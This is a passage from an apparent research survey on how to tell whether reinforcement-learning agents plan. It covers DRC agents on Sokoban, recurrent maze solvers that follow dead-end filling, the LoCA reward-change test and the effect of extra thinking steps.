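The agents' limit of 120 moves is unlikely to explain these losses. DRC takes about 34 moves on average to solve a level with four boxes, so it would need about 60 for seven boxes if the number of moves rose in proportion.

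DRC(3,3)'s small loss with seven boxes partly reflects how well it played with four. If each box were an independent task with the same chance of success, an agent that solves 99% of levels with four boxes would solve 0.99^(7/4), or 98.3%, with seven, a loss of 0.7 points. I2A solved about 90% with four boxes, so it would lose nearly 7 points. Both real losses are about five times as large, presumably because extra boxes get in each other's way. By this rough calculation, the extra boxes affected DRC(3,3) and I2A to a similar degree.

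I2A looks ahead, yet its performance dropped the most, so a large drop does not rule out planning. Its predictive model was trained on boards with four boxes and may have been less accurate with seven.

### Boards larger than the network's output layer

An ordinary DRC cannot play on an 11 by 11 board. Its ConvLSTM layers apply the same weights at every square, so they would work on a board of any size, but its final layers accept only inputs from a 10 by 10 grid.

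Taufeeque and colleagues got round this by replacing the final layers with a simple readout. At each square, a probe estimates the agent's next move from the activity of the last ConvLSTM layer. The readout then combines the average of these estimates over the board, their maximum and the share of squares that favour each move. The researchers fitted the readout's weights on 3,000 ordinary Boxoban levels to reproduce the original network's choices, without retraining the ConvLSTM layers.

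They tried the modified network on a public archive of Sokoban levels and allowed 1,000 steps for the large ones:

| Board size | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side over 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides over 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The scores fall with size, but the archive's large levels are often harder in other ways. The network solved none of the 40 levels in a collection called Nabokosmos, although they all fit on a 10 by 10 board. In Sokoban Jr. 1, an easier collection, it solved 14 of the 19 levels larger than 10 by 10, including one of 18 by 21 squares. So the network can solve levels much larger than those it trained on, and many of its failures have little to do with size.

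Some failures probably come from the readout, which picked the same move as the original output layers about 78% of the time on medium levels. If every disagreement made the level unsolvable, the network would complete a 30-move solution less than once in a thousand attempts, so most disagreements must be harmless, such as taking another route to the same box. But one bad push is enough to make a level unsolvable, even if the rest of the network represented the right plan.

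To test size more directly, Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels where the agent must push boxes through a winding passage of vertical lanes to targets on the far side. The levels look alike and differ mainly in how far the boxes have to travel. The network solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares, which has five lanes, but failed from 16 by 16 upwards however many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the whole route.

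One would expect an agent that can only plan a limited distance ahead to fail suddenly beyond that distance. A purely local rule such as "keep pushing the box along the passage" explains the failure less well, because it should work at any length. However, the team later got the network to solve a 40 by 40 level by scaling some of its weights, so the limit is not a fixed property of its method.

### Levels chosen to be hard for the agent

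Some researchers choose hard levels while the agent is still training, so that the levels become more difficult as it improves. To do this, they need a score that identifies levels that are hard for the agent but that it could learn to solve. One such score is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate on the level. It is highest when p is 50% and zero when the agent always or never solves the level. Another is the agent's best return so far on a level minus its current estimate of its return there. This is large when the agent has succeeded at least once but usually fails.

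In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods in a version of Sokoban. The agents trained on 9 by 9 levels and then played 20 levels from Sokoban Jr. 1, which were up to 13 by 13 squares. Agents that trained on random levels solved none of them, probably because most of the random levels were impossible. Agents whose training levels were chosen by p(1 − p) solved 2% on average, and those trained with the best method solved 51%. That method selected levels by the difference between best and expected return, and made new ones by small changes such as adding or removing a box and its target, which lets difficulty grow gradually.

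The network design and training settings were the same throughout, so the gap between 0% and 51% comes from the choice of training levels. An agent may therefore fail on harder levels only because it wasn't trained on suitable ones. Four of the 20 levels were never solved by any method.

These results are weaker evidence about foresight than other Sokoban scores are. The agents of Mead and colleagues saw only a 5 by 5 area in front of them. They could also reset a level if they got stuck, so a bad push wasted time but did not ruin the level.

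On harder PushWorld puzzles, an agent that searches does much better than one that doesn't. Aichmüller and colleagues trained their system on generated puzzles, then tested it on hand-made ones with larger and more varied shapes. In greedy mode, without search, it solved 93 of 200 new generated puzzles but only 5 of the 63 hand-made ones it could represent. With search, the same network solved all 200 generated puzzles and 48 of the 63 hand-made ones, keeping most of its success as one would expect of planning.

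A flat curve can be misleading when an agent's score is already low. The ordinary PPO agents of Kansky and colleagues solved 11 of the 200 generated puzzles and 4 of the hand-made ones, about 6% in each case, so their score had little room to fall.

### Interpreting a failure or a success

Systems that plan by design also fail on large enough levels. Aichmüller and colleagues trained their system on Sokoban boards of up to 11 by 11 squares with three boxes, and tested it on levels from a 2023 planning competition of up to 99 by 99 squares with 79 boxes. The greedy mode solved 14% of them and the search mode 32%. LAMA, a planning program that does not learn, solved 44%. The search mode could examine only 10,000 options, fewer than the 10,546 moves in the longest example solution for these levels, which helps to explain its low score.

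An agent held to the usual limit of 120 steps cannot solve a level whose shortest solution is longer than that, so researchers need to raise the limit or leave such levels out.

An agent's first mistake is often more informative than its score. A solver can find that mistake by checking after every push whether the level is still solvable. An agent that makes a short level unsolvable with its first push may not have looked ahead at all, or may have misjudged what it found, but it did not run out of time or reach the end of a long plan.

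Taufeeque and colleagues describe a different kind of failure on an ordinary 10 by 10 level. DRC pushes one box onto a target, pushes it off again to make room for another, and keeps swapping the two indefinitely. They compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a known weakness of planning programs that work on one part of a goal at a time. The agent may well have a plan for each box but none that covers both, so its failure does not show that it has no plan.

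Success on difficult levels is just as easy to overrate. A simple rule solves even the largest Blocksworld problems, and a Sokoban level can likewise have a long solution, a large board and many boxes even though the obvious push is never a mistake. Running a few hand-written rules on the same levels would show how many can be solved this way. Guez et al. and Taufeeque et al. compared their networks with other networks and with search programs, but not with such rules.

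## Changing the structure of a puzzle or its rewards

Larger or harder levels usually have the same basic structure as the training levels. Researchers can also change the structure, for example by adding loops to a maze when the training mazes had none, or keep the layout and change which goal gives the largest reward. A rule that worked on every training level can fail after such a change, whereas a planner that has information about the change only has to compute a new plan. The most informative experiments of this kind use mazes and small navigation tasks instead of Sokoban.

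### Solving larger mazes with more iterations

The maze solvers in these experiments receive a picture of the whole maze and mark the squares on the route from start to goal, instead of moving through it. They are trained on solved mazes rather than with rewards. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13 by 13. Their recurrent networks repeat one block of four layers, so they can run for more iterations in testing than in training. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes in 20 iterations and up to 70% in 25. Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted networks to learn a method for solving mazes instead of memorising the answer to each picture, and the benefit of extra iterations fits that aim.

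With many more iterations, however, the answers got worse again. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this overthinking. The original networks saw the maze only at the start and then worked from their own internal state, where errors could build up. Bansal and colleagues therefore fed the picture back in at every iteration. If φₖ is the internal state after k iterations, r the repeated block and x the picture, the update changed from φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁) to

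φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁, x).

They also changed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The training program runs the network for a random number of iterations, treats the result as a new starting point, and then scores the answer after a further random number. It adjusts the weights only for the second stretch. The network therefore practises improving a half-finished answer, and it cannot rely on a trick that works only on, say, the fifth iteration. The full loss is

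L = (1 − α)L_full + αL_progressive,

where L_full is the error after a complete run of 30 iterations, L_progressive is the error after the split run, and α is 0.01 for mazes.

With both changes, networks trained on 9 by 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 by 59 mazes on average. Without the new loss they solved 83%, and without the repeated picture they failed. The networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 201 by 201 mazes, and 20 of the other 26 answers had one wrong pixel.

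Bansal and colleagues then interfered with the networks mid-run. They ran a network for 50 iterations on one maze and copied its internal state into a network that was working on another. The second network replaced the wrong answer with the solution to its own maze. When they moved the goal two steps closer to the start, the network corrected its route within a few iterations. A network that had only retrieved a stored answer at the beginning would not be expected to change it.

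Larger mazes need more iterations partly because information takes time to cross them. Each iteration has five layers, and each layer passes information one square further, so a signal following a corridor of 500 squares needs at least 100 iterations. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) retested one of the released networks on 32 mazes of each size. The network solved all the 9 by 9 mazes at every point from iteration 25 to 120, while its accuracy on 33 by 33 mazes was still rising at iteration 120.

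Some solvers that use repeated computation scale less well to larger puzzles. The network in *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) was trained on 39 by 39 mazes and outputs at most 100 steps of a route at a time. For longer routes, the researchers moved the start to wherever its answer ended and ran it again. This worked almost perfectly on 39 by 39 mazes, but accuracy fell on 99 by 99 mazes.

### Adding loops and moving the start

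All the mazes that Schwarzschild and Bansal used had no loops, so only one route led from start to goal, and the start was always at a dead end. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) changed these two features one at a time. They tested DT-Net, Bansal and colleagues' best maze network, and PI-Net, a network of the same size designed to compute until its internal state settles.

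They first confirmed the results on size. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze, 100 at each of ten sizes from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59 by 59, but its accuracy fell on larger mazes.

In the next test, the start could be anywhere in the maze. On 9 by 9 mazes, the size that DT-Net had trained on, its accuracy fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's fell from 100% to 94%. Some of the new starts were still dead ends by chance, so DT-Net must have failed on more than 28% of the mazes where the start was not a dead end. Its accuracy fell further as more passages led away from the start, and more iterations did not help. Many of its mistakes were in the start square or right beside it.

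Loops reduced accuracy even more. Knutson and colleagues added them by opening each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with a small probability p. Accuracy dropped quickly as p rose above zero, and running DT-Net beyond 30 iterations made no difference.

The way DT-Net failed on loops helped to identify its method. Its answers often included a whole loop from the maze, which is typical of a procedure called dead-end filling. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a forum post, gives the rule: at each step, discard every position that has only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the goal. In this maze, S is the start and G the goal:

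```
#######
#S----#
###-#-#
#---#-#
#-#-###
#-#--G#
#######
```

Two squares are dead ends, one at the bottom of the left-hand column and one at the end of the right-hand passage. Filling them turns the squares next to them into dead ends, and so on. After four steps, eight squares have gone and no dead ends remain:

```
#######
#S--###
###-###
###-###
###-###
###--G#
#######
```

What remains is the route. Now suppose that the original maze also has an opening in the wall to the right of its central square. The right-hand passage then joins up with the route to form a loop. Every square on the loop has at least two open neighbours, so the procedure never removes any of them:

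```
#######
#S----#
###-#-#
###---#
###-###
###--G#
#######
```

The result contains both ways round the loop, one taking two steps and the other six, because dead-end filling does not compare their lengths.

A loop anywhere in the maze, even far from the route, spoils the answer in the same way. A 9 by 9 maze of this type has 25 cells joined by 24 openings, which leaves 16 walls that the generator could open. The share of mazes that dead-end filling solves is therefore

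share solved = (1 − p)¹⁶,

or about 19% when p is 0.1. A 99 by 99 maze has 2,401 such walls, so the procedure would fail on about 91% of these mazes even if p were only 0.001.

Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes of different sizes, with and without loops, and compared the results with DT-Net's answers. The two matched in 98.8% of cases, including cases where both were wrong. The shared mistakes are the strongest evidence of a shared method, because any two correct solvers would agree on a maze with only one route. PI-Net's answers looked similar but often had pieces missing, so few matched exactly. *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes another recurrent solver that also appears to work inwards from the dead ends.

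Even so, DT-Net has not learned dead-end filling exactly. Dead-end filling works just as well when the start is at a junction, because it never removes the start and still fills every branch that leads nowhere, but DT-Net often fails on such mazes. Its 98.8% agreement was measured on mazes that start at a dead end, as in its training, so it is little evidence of how DT-Net behaves on other mazes.

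### Retraining on mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes, some of which had loops. Setting p to 0.01, which puts a loop in about 15% of mazes of that size, sharply raised DT-Net's overall test accuracy. Similarly, in CoinRun, including a few training levels with the coin in a new place made agents much better at seeking it.

The retrained networks handled loops better but did less well as mazes grew. DT-Net trained without loops solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly, but the versions trained with loops lost some of this ability. Knutson and colleagues suspect that the retrained networks had switched to another kind of method, but could not identify it. The effects of size and loops are also hard to separate in these tests, because when p is 0.1, a 9 by 9 maze has 1.6 extra openings on average and a 29 by 29 maze has about 20.

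Networks can learn to handle loops well in mazes of a fixed size. Two solvers in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), with three versions of each, failed only 36 times in 6,000 attempts at 30 by 30 mazes. In 31 of those failures, the network found a valid route that was longer than necessary, usually by two steps. These networks have learned more than how to fill dead ends, but most of their mistakes still come from the part of the task that requires comparing routes.

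Swapping a maze's start and goal is another revealing test, because the squares on the route stay the same. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solves more mazes when it is also run on the swapped versions. As with relabelled Sudokus, the model evidently handles the two versions differently.

### A narrow algorithm is still an algorithm

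These failures do not mean that DT-Net memorised its training mazes. It trained only on 9 by 9 mazes, so it cannot have stored the route through a 99 by 99 maze. Its failures on mazes with loops are also consistent with a solver that follows a specific procedure where that procedure doesn't work. Training did not favour a more general method, because dead-end filling solves every maze without loops, including all the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues suggest that such networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data.

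Whether DT-Net has "learned an algorithm" depends partly on the definition. Knutson and colleagues require a correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems, and conclude that DT-Net only partly qualifies. Dead-end filling is an algorithm even though it fails on loops, so DT-Net's failures on loops are weak evidence that it hasn't learned one. Its failures at junctions are stronger evidence, because the procedure it seems to follow would have succeeded there.

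But an algorithm need not involve planning. Dead-end filling removes squares until only the route remains, without proposing a route and checking where it leads. One could argue that each removal amounts to predicting that a branch leads nowhere. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post that reached the same conclusion about such a network, calls the network technically a learned optimiser, though with a very limited range of goals. By Bush and colleagues' definition, it would still lack a plan to evaluate. DT-Net thus appears to follow a simple rule for discarding squares, even though it solves new mazes, copes with much larger ones and benefits from more computation, all of which people might take as signs of planning.

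An agent's success with one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that it can handle another. DT-Net can solve mazes with more than a hundred times the area of its training mazes and still fail when someone moves the start a few squares. Similarly, DRC's good results on Sokoban levels with seven boxes do not show how it would do on, for example, levels with more targets than boxes, which never occur in Boxoban.

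### Changing a reward in one place

Researchers can change the rewards for reaching a maze's goals and leave the maze itself unchanged. Neuroscientists use such experiments to find out whether people and animals choose by habit or by thinking through the consequences. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea for reinforcement learning as the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test. An agent learns a task, discovers in one small region that a reward has changed, and must then act well everywhere else.

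They used a grid of 25 by 4 squares, but a single row is enough to show how the test works:

```
2-----------P-------->--1
```

The agent, P, is twelve moves from each goal, and reaching either ends the episode. The arrow is a one-way passage, so an agent that enters it can then reach only goal 1.

In the first phase, goal 1 gives 4 points, goal 2 gives 2, and the agent starts from positions all over the row during training. A discount factor of 0.97 reduces a reward on the twelfth move to about 72% of its value. From the middle, goal 1 is worth 2.86 points and goal 2 is worth 1.43, so the agent learns to go right.

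In the second phase, goal 1 gives only 1 point. The agent now always starts at or beyond the one-way passage, so it learns about the lower reward but never returns to the rest of the row. From the middle, goal 1 is now worth 0.72 points, and the best choice is to go left.

In the third phase, the agent again trains from starting points all over the row, and the researchers regularly pause training to test it from around the middle. An agent with a good model only has to change the reward from 4 to 1 in that model and plan again, so it should go left in the first test. An agent that learned by experience that going right from the middle leads to a high reward will keep going right until it has tried this again and received the lower reward.

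The researchers then measure how much extra training the agent needs:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ.

Here fᵢ is the share of episodes in test i in which the agent reaches goal 2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If the tests are 500 steps apart and an agent succeeds in no episodes in the first test, half in the second and all from then on, its regret is 500 × (1 + 0.5) = 750.

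On the 25 by 4 grid, this measure revealed differences between methods that ordinary learning speed did not. The table compares each method's regret when learning the new task from scratch with its regret in the LoCA test. Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning are model-free methods.

| Method | Learning from scratch | LoCA test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
| The same, with irrelevant information added | 32,980 | 0 |
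| Learned model, limited planning | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |

The planner that had to cope with irrelevant information learned from scratch about as slowly as Sarsa(λ). But once it had an accurate model, it adapted to the changed reward immediately, unlike Sarsa(λ). This makes LoCA a better test of whether an agent uses a model than the comparisons of learning speed described earlier.

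MuZero, which searches with a learned model before every move, did not pass. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a cart with a weak engine has to climb a hill, with one goal at the top and another at the bottom. MuZero's regret was 2,240 with its best settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Raising the simulations per move from 50 to 100 made little difference.

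### Why some planners fail to adapt

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, argue that the size of the regret is weak evidence of planning. An agent that fails the first test then trains over the whole area, where almost any method eventually learns the new task. Its speed depends on exploration and on how it represents its surroundings, as well as on any model it uses. They therefore turned LoCA into a yes-or-no test. An agent passes if it learns the first task and then, after training only in the region where the reward changed, comes close to the best possible return from all starting positions. If it never learns the first task well, the result is inconclusive.

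They tried this on three simple methods that planned with a learned model and had learned the first task about equally well. Only one adapted. Another updated its estimate of future reward only for the agent's current position, so what it learned about goal 1 never changed its estimates for the rest of the grid. The third had a model that predicted two steps ahead and assumed the agent would keep behaving as before. Sarsa(λ), which has no model, scored higher than these two because it kept going to goal 1 and collecting its single point, while they mostly moved back and forth.

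Wan and colleagues think that outdated estimates partly explain MuZero's result too. In the row above, a five-move search from the middle stops seven squares short of goal 1. If the estimate for that square still reflects the old reward of 4, the search will recommend going right.

Two other agents failed because of how they stored experience. PlaNet searches with a learned model when it acts, while DreamerV2 uses its model to train a policy on imagined experience. Both learn their models from a large store of past events. In a task where a jointed arm had to reach one of two targets, old rewards in the store interfered with learning the new reward. When the researchers cleared the store, the agents learned the new reward but forgot what they had learned about the rest of the space.

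Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved this problem by deleting old events only when newer ones came from nearby. PlaNet and DreamerV2 then both passed the test on the arm task. A neural-network version of Dyna, an older method that plans with a learned model, also passed on Mountain Car and an 8 by 8 grid. The earlier failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2 therefore came at least partly from the old events they had stored, and do not show that they were unable to plan.

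The timing of a test can also affect the result. On the 8 by 8 grid, two agents with large ordinary stores of experience came close to the best return for a while, then got worse as they lost their older experience. In the original test, the rewards and the effects of actions are predictable. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) adds versions with random rewards and with changes to the effects of actions.

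Passing LoCA shows that an agent can apply new information to places it has not recently visited. But an agent can pass without planning at the moment it acts, as DreamerV2 can by retraining its policy on imagined experience.

The test is also unsuitable for frozen agents such as the DRC networks in the Sokoban experiments. The board they see does not show what each target is worth, and their weights can no longer change, so they may have no way to learn that a reward has changed. They would go to the old goal whether or not they planned. Testing a frozen agent requires a change it can see, such as a wall that appears during play, or an agent with enough memory to learn about its surroundings within an episode.

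### Exploring a new map and then using it

The Memory and Planning Game tests whether a frozen agent can use what it has just learned. In *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020) put the agent on a 4 by 4 grid with a symbol on each square. The agent sees only the symbol on its own square and the symbol it has to reach, and it must discover how the squares connect by moving around. Each time it collects its goal, it earns a point and gets a new goal on the same grid. An episode lasts 100 steps, and the next one uses new symbols.

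An agent cannot memorise routes in training because the grid keeps changing. It has to explore the grid first, and can then combine moves it has made separately into a new route. On an ordinary 4 by 4 grid, two different squares are about 2.7 moves apart on average. An agent that has forgotten the layout needs 8 moves on average to reach a goal, even if it never visits a square twice. The number of goals it collects later in the episode therefore shows whether it uses what it has learned.

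Earlier agents explored well but did not plan. They did about as well as an ideal agent that explores efficiently for each goal and then forgets the whole grid, even though some had a memory that stored each step of the episode. Ritter and colleagues suspected that these agents could retrieve memories but could not do enough computation to combine them.

The Episodic Planning Network stores each move along with what the agent saw before and after it, then processes all these memories together several times, using the same weights each time. After reaching a few goals on a new grid, the agent took the shortest routes. It performed almost as well as a hand-written program that explores without repeating squares and then plans optimally.

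The new agent also did better at navigating with street photographs. In a part of Paris it had never visited, it reached 28.7 goals per episode. Agents with a similar memory but no planning component reached at most 14.5, and one without such a memory reached 10.0. Because the memory was similar, most of the improvement probably came from the planning component.

Ritter and colleagues also trained a separate network to read the distance to the goal from the agent's internal activity. With each extra round of processing, it could read the distance for places farther from the goal. This pattern resembles value iteration, the planning method that VIN imitates, and is much stronger evidence of planning than the score alone.

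However, Ritter and colleagues define planning more broadly than Bush and colleagues do, as choosing actions based on predictions of events that the agent has not yet experienced. Under this definition, an agent could plan by following a map of distances to the goal, without ever forming a sequence of moves. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) also warns against inferring an agent's method from how quickly it adapts. Its agents adapted rapidly to new tasks with strategies that were neither model-free nor model-based in the usual sense, partly by storing the results of useful computation with their memories. Such an agent may have done some of the computation needed to find a route before it learns where the goal is.

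## Giving the agent extra time to think

Researchers can also leave a level unchanged and vary only how long the network works on it before the agent moves. A stored answer or a simple rule of thumb should not improve while the agent waits. But if the network is still building a plan when the level starts, a few extra steps of computation could let it finish the plan before the agent acts.

### Holding the agent still

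At the start of a level, DRC's memory is empty. The network sees the board, makes its three passes and picks a move. In this test, the researchers discard the move, show the network the same board again and let its memory carry over. If i is the encoded picture of the board, g the three passes and s₀ the empty memory, then

sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, i).

After a set number of extra thinking steps, the agent plays as usual. The researchers count how many levels it solves with and without the extra steps, using the same levels and frozen weights. The agent receives no new information or further training, so any improvement beyond chance comes from the extra computation.

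Guez and colleagues trained their networks on unfiltered levels, then gave them up to ten extra thinking steps on medium levels. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 levels. The extra steps raised the share of levels the DRC networks solved by about 5 percentage points, while a flat LSTM with one layer and one pass did not improve. The researchers concluded that DRC had learned a strategy it refines by repeating the same computation, which they regard as an essential property of planning.

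Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same effect in their own DRC(3,3). Six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7 points, and the score fell slightly beyond sixteen steps. They also compared the results level by level:

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| No longer solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher return | 18.98% |
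| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower return | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

When it waited, the agent solved about 29% of the levels it would otherwise have failed, and failed about 3% of those it would otherwise have solved. If the comparison covered all 50,000 medium validation levels, the standard error of the overall gain is about 0.13 percentage points, so the gain is certainly real. Some of the changes on individual levels may still be chance, because an agent that samples its moves can solve a level on one run and fail it on the next.

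On the public archive of Sokoban levels, two to four steps helped with most of the collections, and more steps didn't help further. But the agent needed at least 32 steps to solve one level and 128 to solve another, and it solved a third with up to 16 steps but not with 32 or more. Taufeeque and colleagues tried seven waiting times and reported the best result for each collection, which makes the gains on the small collections look somewhat larger than they are.

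The decline after long waits may occur because the network rarely sees a board stay unchanged for so long in training, so its memory drifts into unfamiliar states. Some maze networks also gave worse answers when they ran for too many iterations.

### Fewer premature pushes

To find out how extra thinking time helps, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded when the agent got each box onto a target. On levels that the agent solved only when given six thinking steps, the agent without those steps placed its first box about four steps too early, and much earlier than on an average level. With the extra time, it stopped making this mistake.

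In one of these levels, the agent without extra time first pushed a box one square to the right. When it then tried to bring a second box to its target, it blocked the way for a third, and the level became unsolvable. When given six thinking steps first, it began with the second box, which left room for the others. The two-box level with the doorway can become unsolvable in a similar way.

Extra time can also shorten a solution. In another level, the agent wandered back and forth before pushing anything when it had no thinking steps, but went straight to the first box when it had them. In a third level, however, waiting made the agent choose a less efficient order and walk further. The table shows that, among levels the agent solved both with and without thinking steps, waiting raised the return more than three times as often as it lowered it.

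The pattern of early pushes is stronger evidence of foresight than the overall gain. An agent that only became slightly more accurate with extra time might make fewer mistakes throughout the level, but here the extra time prevented a first push that looked good and would have caused problems only later. This still doesn't show how the network avoided the push, because a rule such as "leave a box alone if it would block a corridor" could have the same effect once the network had recognised the corridor.

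### Comparing thinking time with A* search

If DRC searches through possible moves, one might expect it to need more time on levels where an ordinary search program has more work to do. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that its thinking time rises with the length of the solution and not with the number of positions that A* explores, although the caption of their plot describes a weak correlation with the latter. A* gives each position n a score

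f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the number of moves made so far and h(n) is an estimate of how many remain. The program always explores the position with the lowest score next. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete solution that A* selects is a shortest one.

In the researchers' program, h(n) is the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target. In the two-box level, box A is two squares from a target and box B is one square away, so the starting position scores 0 + 3. Pushing A once gives 1 + 2, and pushing it again gives 2 + 1. The first step of walking around A gives 1 + 3, so A* explores the fatal pushes first. The shortest solution takes 16 moves, and before the program finishes, it has to explore every position it can reach with a score below 16, including those in which A already blocks the way to B.

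The researchers treat the lack of a clear relation as one reason to doubt that DRC does an explicit search, but say it might be searching with a different heuristic.

Another reason not to expect a close match is that A* explores positions one after another, while DRC updates every square of the board at once. If a network extended many possible paths in parallel, the time it needed would depend mainly on the length of the paths and much less on their number. Levels with longer solutions would then need more thinking steps even if the A* count made no difference, which is roughly what the researchers found. The comparison is therefore evidence against a search that works like A*, but we can conclude little from it about other kinds of search.

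### How the benefit changes during training

Taufeeque and colleagues also measured the effect of thinking steps at different points in training, by subtracting the score without them from the score with eight. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. It grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then remained stable on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

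They suggest that the network gets better at judging when to take extra time on medium levels, so it depends less on being given that time. The benefit could also have declined simply because the agent had fewer failures left to fix. Between 100 million and two billion training steps, the share of medium levels that it failed without added thinking steps fell from 52.1% to 23.4%. If thinking steps always rescued the same proportion of failures, their benefit would fall by more than half. A smaller gain late in training is therefore not a sign that the network has stopped planning and started to rely on habit.

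Bush and colleagues studied early training in their own DRC agent. They saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million and gave each saved version five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels. As probes became more accurate at reading future moves from the network's memory, the thinking steps helped it solve more extra levels. This is consistent with the agent using the extra time to improve a plan, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation alone does not show that one causes the other.

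### Walking in circles

The trained agent sometimes takes extra time without being forced to. It walks in a small circle back to where it started without touching a box, even though this reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this behaviour pacing and argue that it gives the network time to work on its plan.

The researchers recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, after merging those that overlapped. Most began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete and a bad push can do the most damage. When they gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed exactly the same route as before for 30 steps or more, so standing still had much the same effect as walking in a cycle.

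Another possible explanation is that the agent sets off towards one box, changes its plan on the way and turns back. It would then walk in a circle because it had moved too soon, and would gain extra time only by accident. Thinking steps would remove the cycles under this explanation too. In a level built with two equally good routes, the agent did something similar, walking three steps to the right before returning to the start and going left.

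A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the agent learns to take extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions of DRC(3,3) for 800 million steps with an additional action that did nothing. Each ordinary move carried a penalty of 0.1 points, and doing nothing carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the version. The smaller the penalty for doing nothing, the more often the agents did it, while the total number of steps they spent in cycles or doing nothing stayed about the same or fell slightly. If all the cycles were changes of direction, the agents would have little reason to replace them with standing still, even at a lower penalty. Some cycles remained, however, and the researchers accept that a small fraction are probably accidental.

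The rewards help explain why the agent paces only on some levels. At a discount of 0.97 per step, a delay of six steps reduces the value of all later rewards by about 17%. Six thinking steps raise the number of medium levels solved by only about 6%, from roughly 77 to 81 in every 100. An agent that paced for six moves on every level would therefore usually lower its return. Pacing is worthwhile when a bad first push is likely, but the rewards don't encourage the agent to take all the time that would help it solve more levels. This may be why forced thinking steps still raise its score after two billion steps of training.

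Even so, the agent need not explicitly represent that it needs more time. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle did poorly, though somewhat better than always giving the same answer. Training could have produced a simpler tendency to keep moving without pushing anything until one push is clearly best.

### Other reasons why waiting could help

Bush and colleagues warn that an agent may benefit from extra time even if it does not plan. The most obvious alternative explanation is that the network needs time to process the board. Its memory starts empty, and a signal that advances one square per layer update, with nine updates per move, needs more than three moves to follow a winding route of 30 squares. An agent with the rule "push a box only if its route to a target is clear" would therefore do better after waiting, even though it does not compare sequences of moves.

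The comparison with the flat LSTM does not show whether DRC uses the extra time to compare plans or just to collect information from distant squares. The flat LSTM also starts with an empty memory, so its failure to improve shows that waiting does not help every recurrent network. But it has no grid across which information must spread, so it would not need time for that. It is also much weaker at Sokoban than DRC. We would expect waiting to help DRC more under either explanation.

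DRC(1,1), which makes only one layer update per move, also improves with thinking steps and places its first boxes later. But unlike DRC(3,3), it does not solve levels with longer solutions when given more time to wait. Taufeeque and colleagues think its capacity for planning is more limited. Extra forced steps also remove a smaller share of its early cycles, a little over 60% compared with 75% for DRC(3,3).

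A better test would keep the distances in a level fixed and change only whether the obvious push is a mistake. If the network only needed time for information to spread, waiting should change its decisions about equally in both kinds of level. If it had to compare plans, levels where the obvious push was wrong should take longer. Researchers could also look at what changes inside the network while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues found that the plans they could decode improved over five thinking steps. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues traced how competing paths suppress one another, a process that involves more than taking in the board.

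### When extra time makes no difference

The benefit of waiting is small, but this is only weak evidence against planning. DRC solves about 77% of medium levels without any forced steps, and it can keep computing while it walks to the first box. Even without forced steps, it takes more than six steps on average to get its first box onto a target. If the plan is ready before the first important push, more thinking time won't improve it.

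Extra time also cannot overcome every limitation of a planner. DRC failed on the larger zig-zag levels however much extra time it had. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that on large levels the signals marking a path fade as the path gets longer. Strengthening the connections that carry these signals helped the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares.

The test does not work for a network without memory, such as the ResNet. Such a network computes its move probabilities from the current board alone, so showing it the same board again produces the same probabilities. Extra time would not improve its play even if it worked out a complete plan within its layers.

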